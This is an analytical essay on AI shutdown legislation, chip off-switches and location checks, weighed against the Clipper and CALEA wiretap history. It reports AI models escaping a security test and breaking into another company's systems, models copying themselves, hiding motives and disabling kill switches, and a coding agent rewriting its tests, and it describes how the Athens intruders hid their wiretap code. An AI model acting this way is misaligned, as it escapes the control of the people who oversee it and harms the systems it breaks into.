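Embedded blocks are much less mature than firmware licences. Petrie reports no prototype, and chip designers would have to cooperate to put the blocks into a new generation of chips. Designing and manufacturing those chips would take years, and replacing older ones would take longer. Faulty blocks could lock out legitimate users. Sending the nonces out would also export around 10 kilobytes of data, which might worry operators who deliberately keep their data centres offline. Rep. Bill Foster is nonetheless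 planning a bill on chip licensing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the leading proposal for a shutdown duty on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI models had escaped from one of its security tests and broken into another company's systems.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The bill would therefore not cover a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue, or a company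 that kept its model to itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the coverage could change quickly.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would also have to be able to suspend individual accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS had identified as a risk. The risk could be as ordinary as a breach of the company's terms of service. When writing the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

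The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
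- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but the bill sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass could arguably meet the definition, because it is pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that the government's response must be "proportionate".

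The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill requires that the incident has already happened. The announcement also cites two recent events as reasons for the bill, and it isn't clear that either would have qualified. One was the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, which followed government concern about what the models could do. The other was the OpenAI break-in, which began during a test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the bill's exclusion for testing would seem to rule out an identical event. DHS might reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model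 which has broken out is no longer in one. The published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it may have been written without such a case in mind.

Unlike an ordinary wiretap, an order would not need a judge's approval in advance. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, so a shutdown would not destroy the model. DHS could inspect the company's premises to check compliance.

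A company that lacked the required shutdown capability could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The revenue threshold is about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed the daily revenue from the technology of a company that only just met it. Companies would get 30 days to correct minor violations and technical defects without penalty.

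### California's earlier attempt

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, developers would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown." Early drafts alarmed people who release open models, because the bill seemed to make developers responsible for copies held by others. Wiener amended it so that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were put to risky uses.

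The Lieu–Moran bill has a similar cost threshold but also lets the federal government order a shutdown. It does not define "shut down", and it lacks SB 1047's explicit limit to models the developer controls.

### What a shutdown can reach

That limit matters because of how developers distribute models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud provider, and users send in requests and receive answers. The operator can stop the model for everyone by rejecting requests or turning off the servers, and users can't prevent it.

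Some developers publish their weights instead. People download the file, copy it, modify it and run it on their own machines, and these copies never need to contact the developer. The developer can take the file off its website and shut down its servers, but it can't recall the copies. It could add an expiry check to the software that runs the model, but users could run the weights with different software. The same problem arises if somebody steals the weights.

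The Lieu–Moran bill barely addresses this. When updating the definitions, DHS would have to consider how companies make weights available, but the bill does not explain what a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights must be able to do about the published copies. Lieu seems mainly concerned with hosted models. In CNBC's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he attributed the bill's urgency to unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers do not publish the weights.

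A chip off-switch could in principle stop a released model, because it disables the chip regardless of what software is running. But a licensor would have to know which chips were running the model or else disable far more chips than necessary, and it could not disable the many chips already in use that have no switch.

### The argument over the bill

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill because no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that requiring this ability would help the industry, since companies that can stop their agents will be able to use them for more important work and win more customers. If he is right, developers already have a good commercial reason to build it, and the government's power to order a shutdown is the more important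 part of the bill.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks discussion of kill switches is premature. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes an NBC interview in which Gates said that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that talk of kill switches shows how "nontechnical" some people are. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises nearly the opposite doubt, that the switch might fail when needed, and reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch.

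Gates is right that an operator can normally stop a hosted model today, but that also means the duty should be easy to meet. Semafor's objection is harder to answer, because a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers would be as far out of its developer's reach as one with published weights. The bill makes tampering with a shutdown mechanism grounds for an emergency order, but the order would go to the developer, who might no longer be able to carry it out. Monitoring would be more useful in that case, since it might catch the model before it copied itself.

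A shutdown could also harm hospitals, banks and software companies, which build products on a few hosted models. An order to stop one of those models would stop the products that depend on it. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised a related worry about a different bill when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Lieu–Moran thresholds would exempt most such software from the kill-switch requirement, but an order against the underlying model would still affect it. The Lieu–Moran bill tells DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and lists backup systems among the possible measures.

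Paul was objecting to the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. The bill would also have required a shutdown mechanism, but it let the companies decide whether to use it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass it in September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Paul did. Paul offered a committee to study the subject instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

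The House bill has not advanced either and was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise it expires and its sponsors will have to start again. They would do so from a stronger position, because House Democrats take the majority in January and have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would veto anything a Democratic Congress sent him, but Giella describes AI as one of the few subjects the two parties still work on together.

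## Which AI mechanisms count as exceptional access

Critics have called location checks a new Clipper chip, and supporters reply that the comparison is misguided. The definition of exceptional access helps to settle this, because it gives five questions to ask about any mechanism:

1. Does a law require it?
2. Does someone build it in before any particular case arises?
3. Does someone other than the user hold it?
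4. Does it work without the user's cooperation?
5. Does it expose the user's data or hand over control of the user's system?

A mechanism counts only if every answer is yes. CALEA qualifies because carriers must have the wiretap function ready and the subscriber has no say in its use. Clipper, the most famous example, does not quite qualify because it was voluntary. The test is still useful because it separates a mechanism's legal status from what it can do. Most of the AI mechanisms are still proposals, so the practical question is whether they would qualify if a law required them.

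Exceptional access must work without the cooperation of the party it targets, which is the condition most easily overlooked. A court order to unlock a phone does not meet it, because the court can punish a suspect who refuses but the phone stays locked. A duty to file reports or admit inspectors also depends on cooperation, so it is not exceptional access, however burdensome.

### Reading, stopping and altering

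Someone with power over another person's machine might read what is on it, stop it or alter what it does. Security engineers describe these as threats to secrecy, availability and integrity. Clipper and CALEA concern secrecy because they were meant to let police listen to calls, not to cut them off or change what the callers said. Most AI mechanisms concern a chip's location, its availability or the labelling of AI output.

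A leaked conversation stays leaked, and the victim may never find out. The owner of a stopped machine notices at once and may be able to restart it, although a hospital might not have time to wait. Altered results can be worse than either, because the owner keeps trusting them. Because these harms differ, some of the evidence from the 1990s does not apply here. One of the main objections to key recovery was that stored keys destroy forward secrecy, so a thief who stole them could decrypt years of old calls. A thief who stole the key to a chip off-switch could stop a great many chips but would learn nothing about past work on them.

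A single mechanism can threaten more than one of these things. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says operating licences would have the advantage of forcing owners to keep their chips updated, so that manufacturers could fix security flaws remotely. But whoever signs the updates also decides how the chip behaves, so a mechanism for stopping the chip could also be used to alter it. Petrie's embedded blocks raise a similar concern because they would make an unlicensed chip give wrong answers, which is dangerous if the answers are only slightly wrong rather than obviously so.

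The same CNAS paper describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The exporter could adjust this limit after the sale. The chips would keep running, but their owner could not combine enough of them to train a leading AI model, so the exporter would still have control over the user's system.

### The test applied

For chips, the user is the company that owns and runs them. For hosted models, either the developer or its customers could be considered the user, and whether a mechanism counts as exceptional access depends on which is meant.

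| Mechanism | Legal requirement | Who holds it | Works without the user's cooperation? | What it puts at risk | Exceptional access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | Proposed, as one of several options | Operator of the landmark servers | No. The owner can block the replies and the chip keeps running | Secrecy of the chip's rough location | No |
| Chip off-switch | None yet | Manufacturer or regulator | Yes. The chip stops when its licence lapses | Availability, and perhaps integrity | Yes, if a law required it |
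| Shutdown duty | Proposed | The developer | Yes against customers, no against the developer | Availability of the model | No for the developer, arguably for customers |
| Watermark with a secret detection key | Depends on the country | The developer, or anyone it gives the key to | Yes, unless the user removes the watermark | Labelling of output | No, unless the watermark identifies the user |
| Government evaluators | Proposed | Government staff | Only partly | Secrecy of unreleased models | Borderline |

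The ping check fails the test mainly because an owner can unplug a cable and the chip will keep working, unless missing a ping also makes the chip lose its operating licence.

A chip off-switch is the clearest case of exceptional access among the AI mechanisms. The chip stops when its owner refuses to cooperate. As with Clipper, someone other than the owner has the final say, although the two mechanisms put different things at risk.

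The shutdown duty is harder to classify. A developer that switches off its model is controlling its own system, even under a government order. To the customer, though, the arrangement looks similar to CALEA. The law requires an intermediary to build a function, officials order the intermediary to use it, and the customer cannot object in time. The Lieu–Moran bill would even let officials identify individual accounts for suspension. The main difference is that a wiretap exposes private information, while a suspension removes a service that the developer could have withdrawn anyway.

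A watermark is a signal hidden in AI output, such as a slight bias in the choice of words. If the detection key is secret, only its holder can check for the signal. An official with the key must already have the text to test it, and learns only that it probably came from a particular model. Clipper's access field, by contrast, gave officials the key to decrypt the conversation. If the watermark also encoded an account number, the holder could trace an anonymous pamphlet to its author, and a watermark that the law required to do this would be exceptional access. Watermarks also pose a risk to integrity in designs that use the same key to add and detect the signal, because a dishonest holder could mark a person's own writing as AI-made.

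### Evaluators inside AI companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government access to AI models through people rather than code. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, government evaluators would work within AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

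In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy describes the evaluators' role as "an outside set of eyes", and Jacobs describes the halting power as a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. That power resembles a shutdown duty, because the company would still have to carry out the order.

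The evaluators are a hard case because they meet some conditions easily and others only in part. A law would require them, they would work for someone other than the company, they would be in place before anything went wrong, and they would see valuable secrets. But their access would be closer to a bank examination than to a wiretap, because they would need the company to provide an account, computing time and people to explain how the system works. A company willing to break the law could withhold these or provide a misleading version of the model.

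Whether the evaluators' access counts as exceptional access depends on its details. Testing models on the company's machines, with its staff present, would be an inspection. A legally required permanent login that opened the model's weights or customers' conversations without help from staff would be exceptional access in the full sense, and would threaten secrecy much as Clipper did. Even ordinary inspection carries some of that risk, because evaluators with accounts at every leading company would be obvious targets for spies to recruit or hack.

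Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarises the July version of one bill, under which a new official in the Commerce Department would license and oversee these organisations. The government made a similar change in the 1990s, when it moved from holding Clipper keys itself to letting private recovery agents hold them. Independent testing may reassure a company that distrusts the government, but an outsider would still hold the company's secrets. The other bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before a model's release. This approval is a licence in the ordinary legal sense and, unlike a chip's operating licence, needs no lock in the technology.

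### One switch, four holders

In a hypothetical case, a company in Malaysia has 10,000 American AI chips, each of which stops when it receives a message signed with a certain key. Only the holder of the key changes, while the circuits and code stay the same.

If the company holds the key itself, the switch protects against theft by letting the company disable a stolen chip. This would not count as exceptional access, but a hacker who obtained the key could still stop the whole fleet.

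If the manufacturer holds the key, the customer can no longer prevent its use, but may have agreed to this in a contract, and can sue or buy from someone else next time. Some firms already sell operating licences that work this way on a smaller scale. CNAS praises Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run on a device, and contrasts it with Clipper. The contrast is fair on secrecy, since the module protects the customer's data, but the two are closer on control than CNAS suggests. Apple decides what counts as legitimate, and the customer's main protection is that no law requires anyone to buy an Apple device.

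If the Malaysian government requires the switch and holds the key, the switch is exceptional access. The company can no longer avoid it by changing suppliers, but it can go to a Malaysian court, and its owners and staff can lobby or vote. If the US government holds the key, the company has much less recourse. It may have no standing in an American court, and the US government could use the switch as leverage in a dispute unrelated to the company. Chinese officials have objected to much weaker requirements than a kill switch. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that they had condemned a group of chip measures that includes the Chip Security Act, which would not require a kill switch.

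The American government may also, in effect, control any switch that an American manufacturer controls. The manufacturer has to obey American law, so a foreign customer who accepts its switch has to consider whether the government could order the manufacturer to use it.

Who holds the key thus determines whose interests the switch serves and what the owner can do about misuse. It also affects the scale of an accident, because the company's key controls one fleet while the manufacturer's might control every chip it has sold. A bug in the signature-checking code would be equally dangerous in all four cases. Whether a mechanism is called exceptional access therefore does not show whether it is secure.

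### The Action Fund's rebuttal

*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives three reasons why location checks are not a new Clipper. The checks would need only a software update, while Clipper required new hardware. They could not read what a chip is computing. Companies would run them openly, while Clipper was a classified government programme.

The strongest point is that location checks don't let anyone read a user's data. A ping gives a rough location, to within about 50 miles by the Action Fund's estimate, and a landmark server could not reconstruct anyone's data from a million replies. For people worried about secrecy, the ability to read data was most of what made Clipper objectionable.

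The hardware point is much weaker. Key recovery did in software what Clipper did in a chip, and the same cryptographers opposed it for much the same reasons. Software is easier to repair or remove after a mistake, but that does not make a software mandate a different kind of mandate.

The claim that companies would control the data is only partly true. The Action Fund says companies would notify the government "only" after confirming a diversion, but elsewhere on the same page it says credible evidence would be enough. The June 2026 U.S. House text goes further than either version. Under it, Commerce would require reports of inconclusive checks, keep its own record of chips, and be able to verify a chip's location in whatever manner it thought appropriate. The government would not get a live feed, but the data would not necessarily stay with the companies.

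The claim that the chip's owner would control the software is also in tension with the purpose of the Act, because the people the Act is meant to catch are owners. If they really control the check, they can turn it off, and officials can only draw conclusions from the missing pings. The owner's control is a good reason to deny that pings are exceptional access, but it also limits how much pings can achieve against a smuggler.

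The Action Fund overstates the law when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it relies on says that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. The clause does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one, and the June text also says that it leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers untouched. Its cybersecurity protection is slightly weaker than that of the July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, which covered mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June text covers only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

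Even so, the Action Fund's main conclusion is right. A ping check exposes very little, and an owner can refuse it and still use the chip.

### Whether a reporting channel is a foothold

A critic can accept all of this and still object to the mandate on the grounds that, once the law requires every exported chip to respond to an outside server, it is a small step to make the chip stop working without that response. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a version of this argument about the 2025 bill. It warns that attackers could use the location mechanism as an entry point to disable chips and that policymakers could go on to require kill switches, and it compares the mechanism directly with Clipper.

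The policy half of the warning had some basis in the original text. The Senate bill of May 2025 ordered Commerce to study workload checks and ways to modify smuggled chips, and to require any such mechanism within two years if the study found it appropriate. But the centre went too far in saying that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, because the study had to come first.

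Later drafts removed both subjects from the study and added the clause about kill switches. The June text still requires Commerce to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and allows it to require "enhanced" mechanisms later. It is debatable whether Commerce could choose a kill switch under that power, because the clause states only that the Act does not direct it to.

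A ping check and an off-switch both need a signing key in the chip, software that exchanges messages with an outside server, and a record of who has which chip. The off-switch also needs a gate that blocks the chip when permission runs out. A ping program can be limited to signing a number it receives, so it doesn't have to obey commands.

Most of the shared parts would exist without the mandate. Advanced AI chips already have signing keys, and their manufacturers already issue firmware updates, so a manufacturer could probably add a crude gate to many of them without any location law. A ping mandate would mostly add administrative parts: a duty to keep the channel working, a list of chips and their users, and officials accustomed to getting answers. These would make a later off-switch cheaper and easier to enforce.

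That is a reasonable argument against the mandate, but it concerns what the government might do next. The ping check becomes exceptional access only when a failed check has consequences inside the chip. A geofence, which the bill's clause names alongside the kill switch, would have such consequences because it would stop or slow a chip outside its approved area.

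## Whether a required mechanism adds flaws

A ping check would leave a chip running whatever the result, but it still adds software to a working machine. The exceptional access critique's first premise is that such additions create new ways for a system to fail. The code can contain bugs, the people who operate the system can make mistakes, take bribes or fall for a forged request, and audits may not be carried out.

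The added risk falls mostly on people the mechanism does not target. Police wiretap very few people, but CALEA put a wiretap function into equipment that served ordinary telephone customers across the country. A flaw in that function could expose any of them.

### The Athens affair

In the best-documented example, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network from August 2004 to March 2005 by misusing wiretap software in its switches, the computers that connect calls. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from depositions to a parliamentary inquiry. When it was published, investigators still did not know who was responsible.

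Ericsson, which made the switches, supplied its lawful wiretapping system in two parts. One part, inside the switch, copied a call and sent the copy to a police line. The other was a management program in which the phone company's staff entered each warrant. Each part kept a list that an auditor could compare with the other, and a tap in the switch with no matching warrant in the program was probably illegal.

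Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the part that copied calls. The company did not have the program that would normally help to expose misuse, and because it wasn't using the function, its staff had little reason to watch it. Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day the prime minister learned that his phone was bugged.

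The attack worked like this:

1. The intruders altered 29 of the switch's roughly 1,760 blocks of code. They could do this without restarting the switch, because Ericsson had designed it to accept updates while running.
2. The altered code started taps directly, so no request appeared in any warrant system.
3. The switch sent a copy of each tapped call to mobile phones that the intruders controlled.
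4. The rogue software kept its list of targets in a hidden part of memory and removed itself from the lists of running programs that technicians saw. Typing six spaces after a harmless command switched off the log.

In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages. The resulting error reports led Ericsson to the rogue code, which was equivalent to about 6,500 lines.

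Because of the dormant function, the intruders did not have to write their own code to copy calls. They might have succeeded without it, since they were very skilled and already controlled the switches. The missing management program might not have caught them either, because they hid their list so well. Vodafone also kept poor records. It stored the switches' transaction logs for only five days, and an upgrade during the investigation erased other logs. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both blamed the built-in wiretap interface, but that Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure.

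End-to-end encryption, which protects a call from one phone to the other, might have defeated the attack. Vodafone's network encrypted calls between a phone and the nearest base station but not inside the core network, where the intruders were. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that end-to-end encryption would also have made lawful wiretaps very difficult.

Greece had not mandated the function in Vodafone's switches. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) traces the interface to European standards modelled on CALEA. A feature that police in one country require can thus end up in equipment sold to a foreign company that neither wants the feature nor monitors it. The same could happen with AI chips if a manufacturer found it easier to put one version of its firmware on every chip than to keep a separate version for exports.

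### Flaws in CALEA switches

Before Congress passed CALEA, the computer scientist David Farber testified that telephone software was already enormously complex, and that redesigning it for wiretaps within three years could make the network less reliable. The problems Landau describes were mainly with security rather than reliability.

Landau's most striking evidence comes from Dickie George, a former technical director at the NSA. Manufacturers that wanted to sell CALEA-compliant switches to the Defense Department had to submit them to the NSA for testing, and George told her in 2011 that the agency had found security problems in every switch it tested. This is a second-hand account from a prominent critic of exceptional access, and it omits how many switches were tested, how severe the problems were and whether the wiretap function caused them. Telephone switches also had security weaknesses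 before the mandate. In 1997, a year before CALEA's duties took effect, a teenager broke into a switch that required no authentication and cut off communications at an airport in Massachusetts for six hours.

Other flaws were clearly in the access function itself. The industry standard for CALEA switches did not require authentication of people who accessed tapped calls or the data about them. In 2010 Tom Cross, an IBM researcher, found that Cisco's published design for tapping internet traffic let unauthorised people intercept communications. When Landau asked the Federal Communications Commission in 2011 whether it checked CALEA switches for such weaknesses, its staff told her they had never thought about it.

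Landau, Bellovin and Blaze had earlier explained why mandated code might be worse than ordinary code. A phone company does not need wiretap software for its own business, so it has little reason to pay for high quality. Few friendly experts get to examine the software, while criminals and spies who find a hole will keep quiet about it. Landau adds that carriers came to deliver wiretaps over the internet instead of private lines, and that specialist firms now sit between some carriers and the police. These changes made CALEA easier to comply with but gave hackers more places to break in.

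In a passage reproduced on Alec Muffett's blog, Blaze called wiretap interfaces in every switch "an open invitation to foreign adversaries". At the House Oversight Committee's *Salt Typhoon* hearing (2025), he proposed ongoing security tests and a rule that wiretap functions be off by default. Testing would address the gap that Landau found at the Commission. Turning the functions off might help less, because the Athens intruders activated one that Vodafone wasn't using.

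### The case against mandates on chips

Nvidia applied the same reasoning to AI chips in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company said built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and create single points of failure. Its processors are in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so the damage could extend well beyond AI companies. Nvidia also argued that mandating a weakness would reverse normal security policy. When researchers discovered the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and industry worked together to remove them.

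This is a good argument against a chip off-switch, but it hardly applies to location checks. Nvidia accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", and contrasted them with permanent controls in hardware. It has since gone beyond optional software, announcing on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI would have to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the chips' identity and location for government audits. The requirement comes from a supplier, not the law, but Nvidia evidently believes it can check locations without making its chips unacceptably insecure.

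The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects both to location checks and to the kill switches that might follow. It argues that American and allied customers use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who broke the mechanism might learn where sensitive military or government systems are. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act reduces this danger by covering only chips outside the United States, though allied governments' chips could still be affected.

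The centre's warning about older chips is more persuasive. Owners may keep using chips after the manufacturer stops updating them, and any flaw in the location software would then go unfixed. The centre's claim that the mechanism would need more components and power is much weaker, at least for pings, because signing an occasional message takes very little computation.

The centre also says a flaw in Clipper allowed unauthorised access through the back door. But the flaw Blaze found let users escape escrow, and did not let outsiders listen to their calls.

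### What a location check would add

The ping method would use several features that data-centre chips already have, but it would also need new software, servers and staff:

| Part of the system | Already present? | What a ping mandate would change |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key and attestation | Yes. Cloud providers use them to check that nobody has altered a machine's software | The chip would sign more messages |
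| Temperature and power monitoring | Yes | Nothing |
| Software to sign and relay replies to pings | Only in prototypes and early products | New code would handle messages from outside |
| Connection to landmark servers | Usually, but not in isolated clusters | An isolated cluster would need an outside connection |
| Landmark and reporting servers | Not as a general system | A new operator would hold records of chip locations |
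| Reporting procedure | No | Staff would have to investigate failures and decide which to report |

The outside connection could be the most dangerous addition, because it would remove isolated data centres' main protection against remote attack. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that these sites could use physical audits, which the June text also permits. This risk would arise only if the Commerce Department insisted on pings at those sites.

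The servers would need an operator too. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a third party certified by BIS, because companies that ran the system themselves might have a conflict of interest. It also recommends that a single body track where every chip is supposed to be. Both proposals would make the checks harder to manipulate, but the operator would have to protect the records. CSET thinks the system is affordable and would help investigators, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

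### When a check fails by accident

A mechanism can harm lawful users even when no one attacks it. At 4.30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a security certificate (a signed credential with an expiry date) lapsed in Ericsson software that the British mobile operator O2 used to manage its customers' connections, and the software stopped working. The British regulator Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019) found that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. It mainly cut off mobile data, but some people also could not make calls or receive messages. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported that the same fault hit SoftBank's customers in Japan, and that the O2 outage disrupted London's transport timetable service and some NHS trusts.

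Ericsson had written the certificate directly into its code, and O2 did not know it could cause a failure. The two companies needed about 12 hours to find a fix. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate precautions.

An operating licence is also a signed credential that expires, though the chip's owner would at least know about it. Early renewal would prevent many accidents. Suppose that licences last seven days and the licensor's servers fail for 23 hours. If every chip renews at the last moment, and the expiry times are evenly spread, the proportion of chips that stop is

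23 hours ÷ 168 hours ≈ 14%.

If every chip renews daily, none of them stops, because each has about six days left when the outage begins.

That margin does not protect against a fault in the chip's own licence-checking software, which would be closer to what happened at O2. Every chip running the faulty version might stop at the same time. Petrie's embedded off-switches would also lose their usage allowance in a blackout, so a data centre would need new licences before it could restart, even if it had just renewed the old ones.

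Ping checks can also fail by accident, but the consequences are much milder if the system only files reports, because officials can repeat the test or ask the owner for an explanation while the chip keeps running. IAPS expects that the strictest distance rule would often fail to confirm nearby chips. Under that rule, a reporting system would waste a lot of investigators' time, while a system that required a successful ping to renew each chip's licence could shut down much of an honest customer's data centre.

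The milder system also gives a smuggler more time, because a diverted chip keeps working during the investigation. Automatic shutdown would disable the chip sooner, but false alarms would also shut down chips belonging to honest owners.

### How much existing features help

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Action Fund replies that location software would rely on channels Nvidia already uses for attestation and introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also argues that a chip's existing security module can sign a reply without exposing other data.

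This reply is largely convincing for ping checks on chips that are already online. Cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep attestation secure, whereas phone companies had little reason of their own to maintain wiretap software. But the reply does not cover flaws in the new relay software or the servers. Reusing a feature does not make it safe either, since the Athens intruders also exploited software that was already there. A ping program that can only sign replies is better protection, because an attacker who abuses it cannot read a customer's data or stop the chip.

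The argument fails for a chip off-switch. A firmware version might need little new code, but a bug in that code could disable the chip. Petrie's version would add thousands of circuits, and a software update could not fix a design flaw in them.

The argument that a mandate would reuse existing mechanisms is stronger for a shutdown duty on hosted models, because developers can already turn off their own servers. The main addition would be the emergency order, and staff would need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine before acting on it. Physical audits add nothing to the chip, so they introduce no new software flaws.

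## Root keys and licence servers as targets

An attacker who exploits a software bug has to find and break into vulnerable machines one at a time. Stealing a secret that many machines share can be far more efficient. The second premise of the exceptional access critique is that mandates create such secrets, and that each secret becomes more valuable to a thief with every system it opens.

Suppose a thief could gain $5,000 by taking control of one AI chip, but breaking into it costs $10,000. The attack would lose money. If one key controls 100,000 of those chips, the key is worth $500 million to the thief, and stealing it would be profitable even at a cost of $50 million. The key's owner can also afford better security, but it has to stop every attempt.

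### What Clipper kept in one place

Clipper's most valuable secrets were the two escrow agents' databases of key components and the family key in every decrypt processor. A thief would have needed both databases to rebuild any device key, and the family key to remove the outer layer of encryption from each LEAF. The family key was probably the easiest of these to steal, since every listening site needed a copy. With the family key alone, an eavesdropper could have identified the device making a call but not heard the conversation.

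A thief who had all of them could have decrypted any Clipper call, including calls recorded years earlier, and the only remedy would have been to replace the phones. Few people bought Clipper phones, so the databases never became very valuable targets, and later systems provide better evidence.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American phone and internet companies. That November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, the agencies said.

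A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) confirmed that the hackers had reached the carriers' CALEA wiretap systems, but said those systems were one of several targets and not always the way in. At two of the victims, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. CALEA systems also handle court orders for watching foreign agents, so Beijing could learn from a stolen list of targets which of its spies the FBI had found.

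Estimates of the damage have grown. In *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) counts at least nine major American providers among the victims, including Verizon and AT&T. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell cites warnings from US agencies that the campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. She complains that Verizon and AT&T never gave her evidence that they had removed the intruders. Starks (2026) reported in September, in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, that federal officials still describe the group as a threat.

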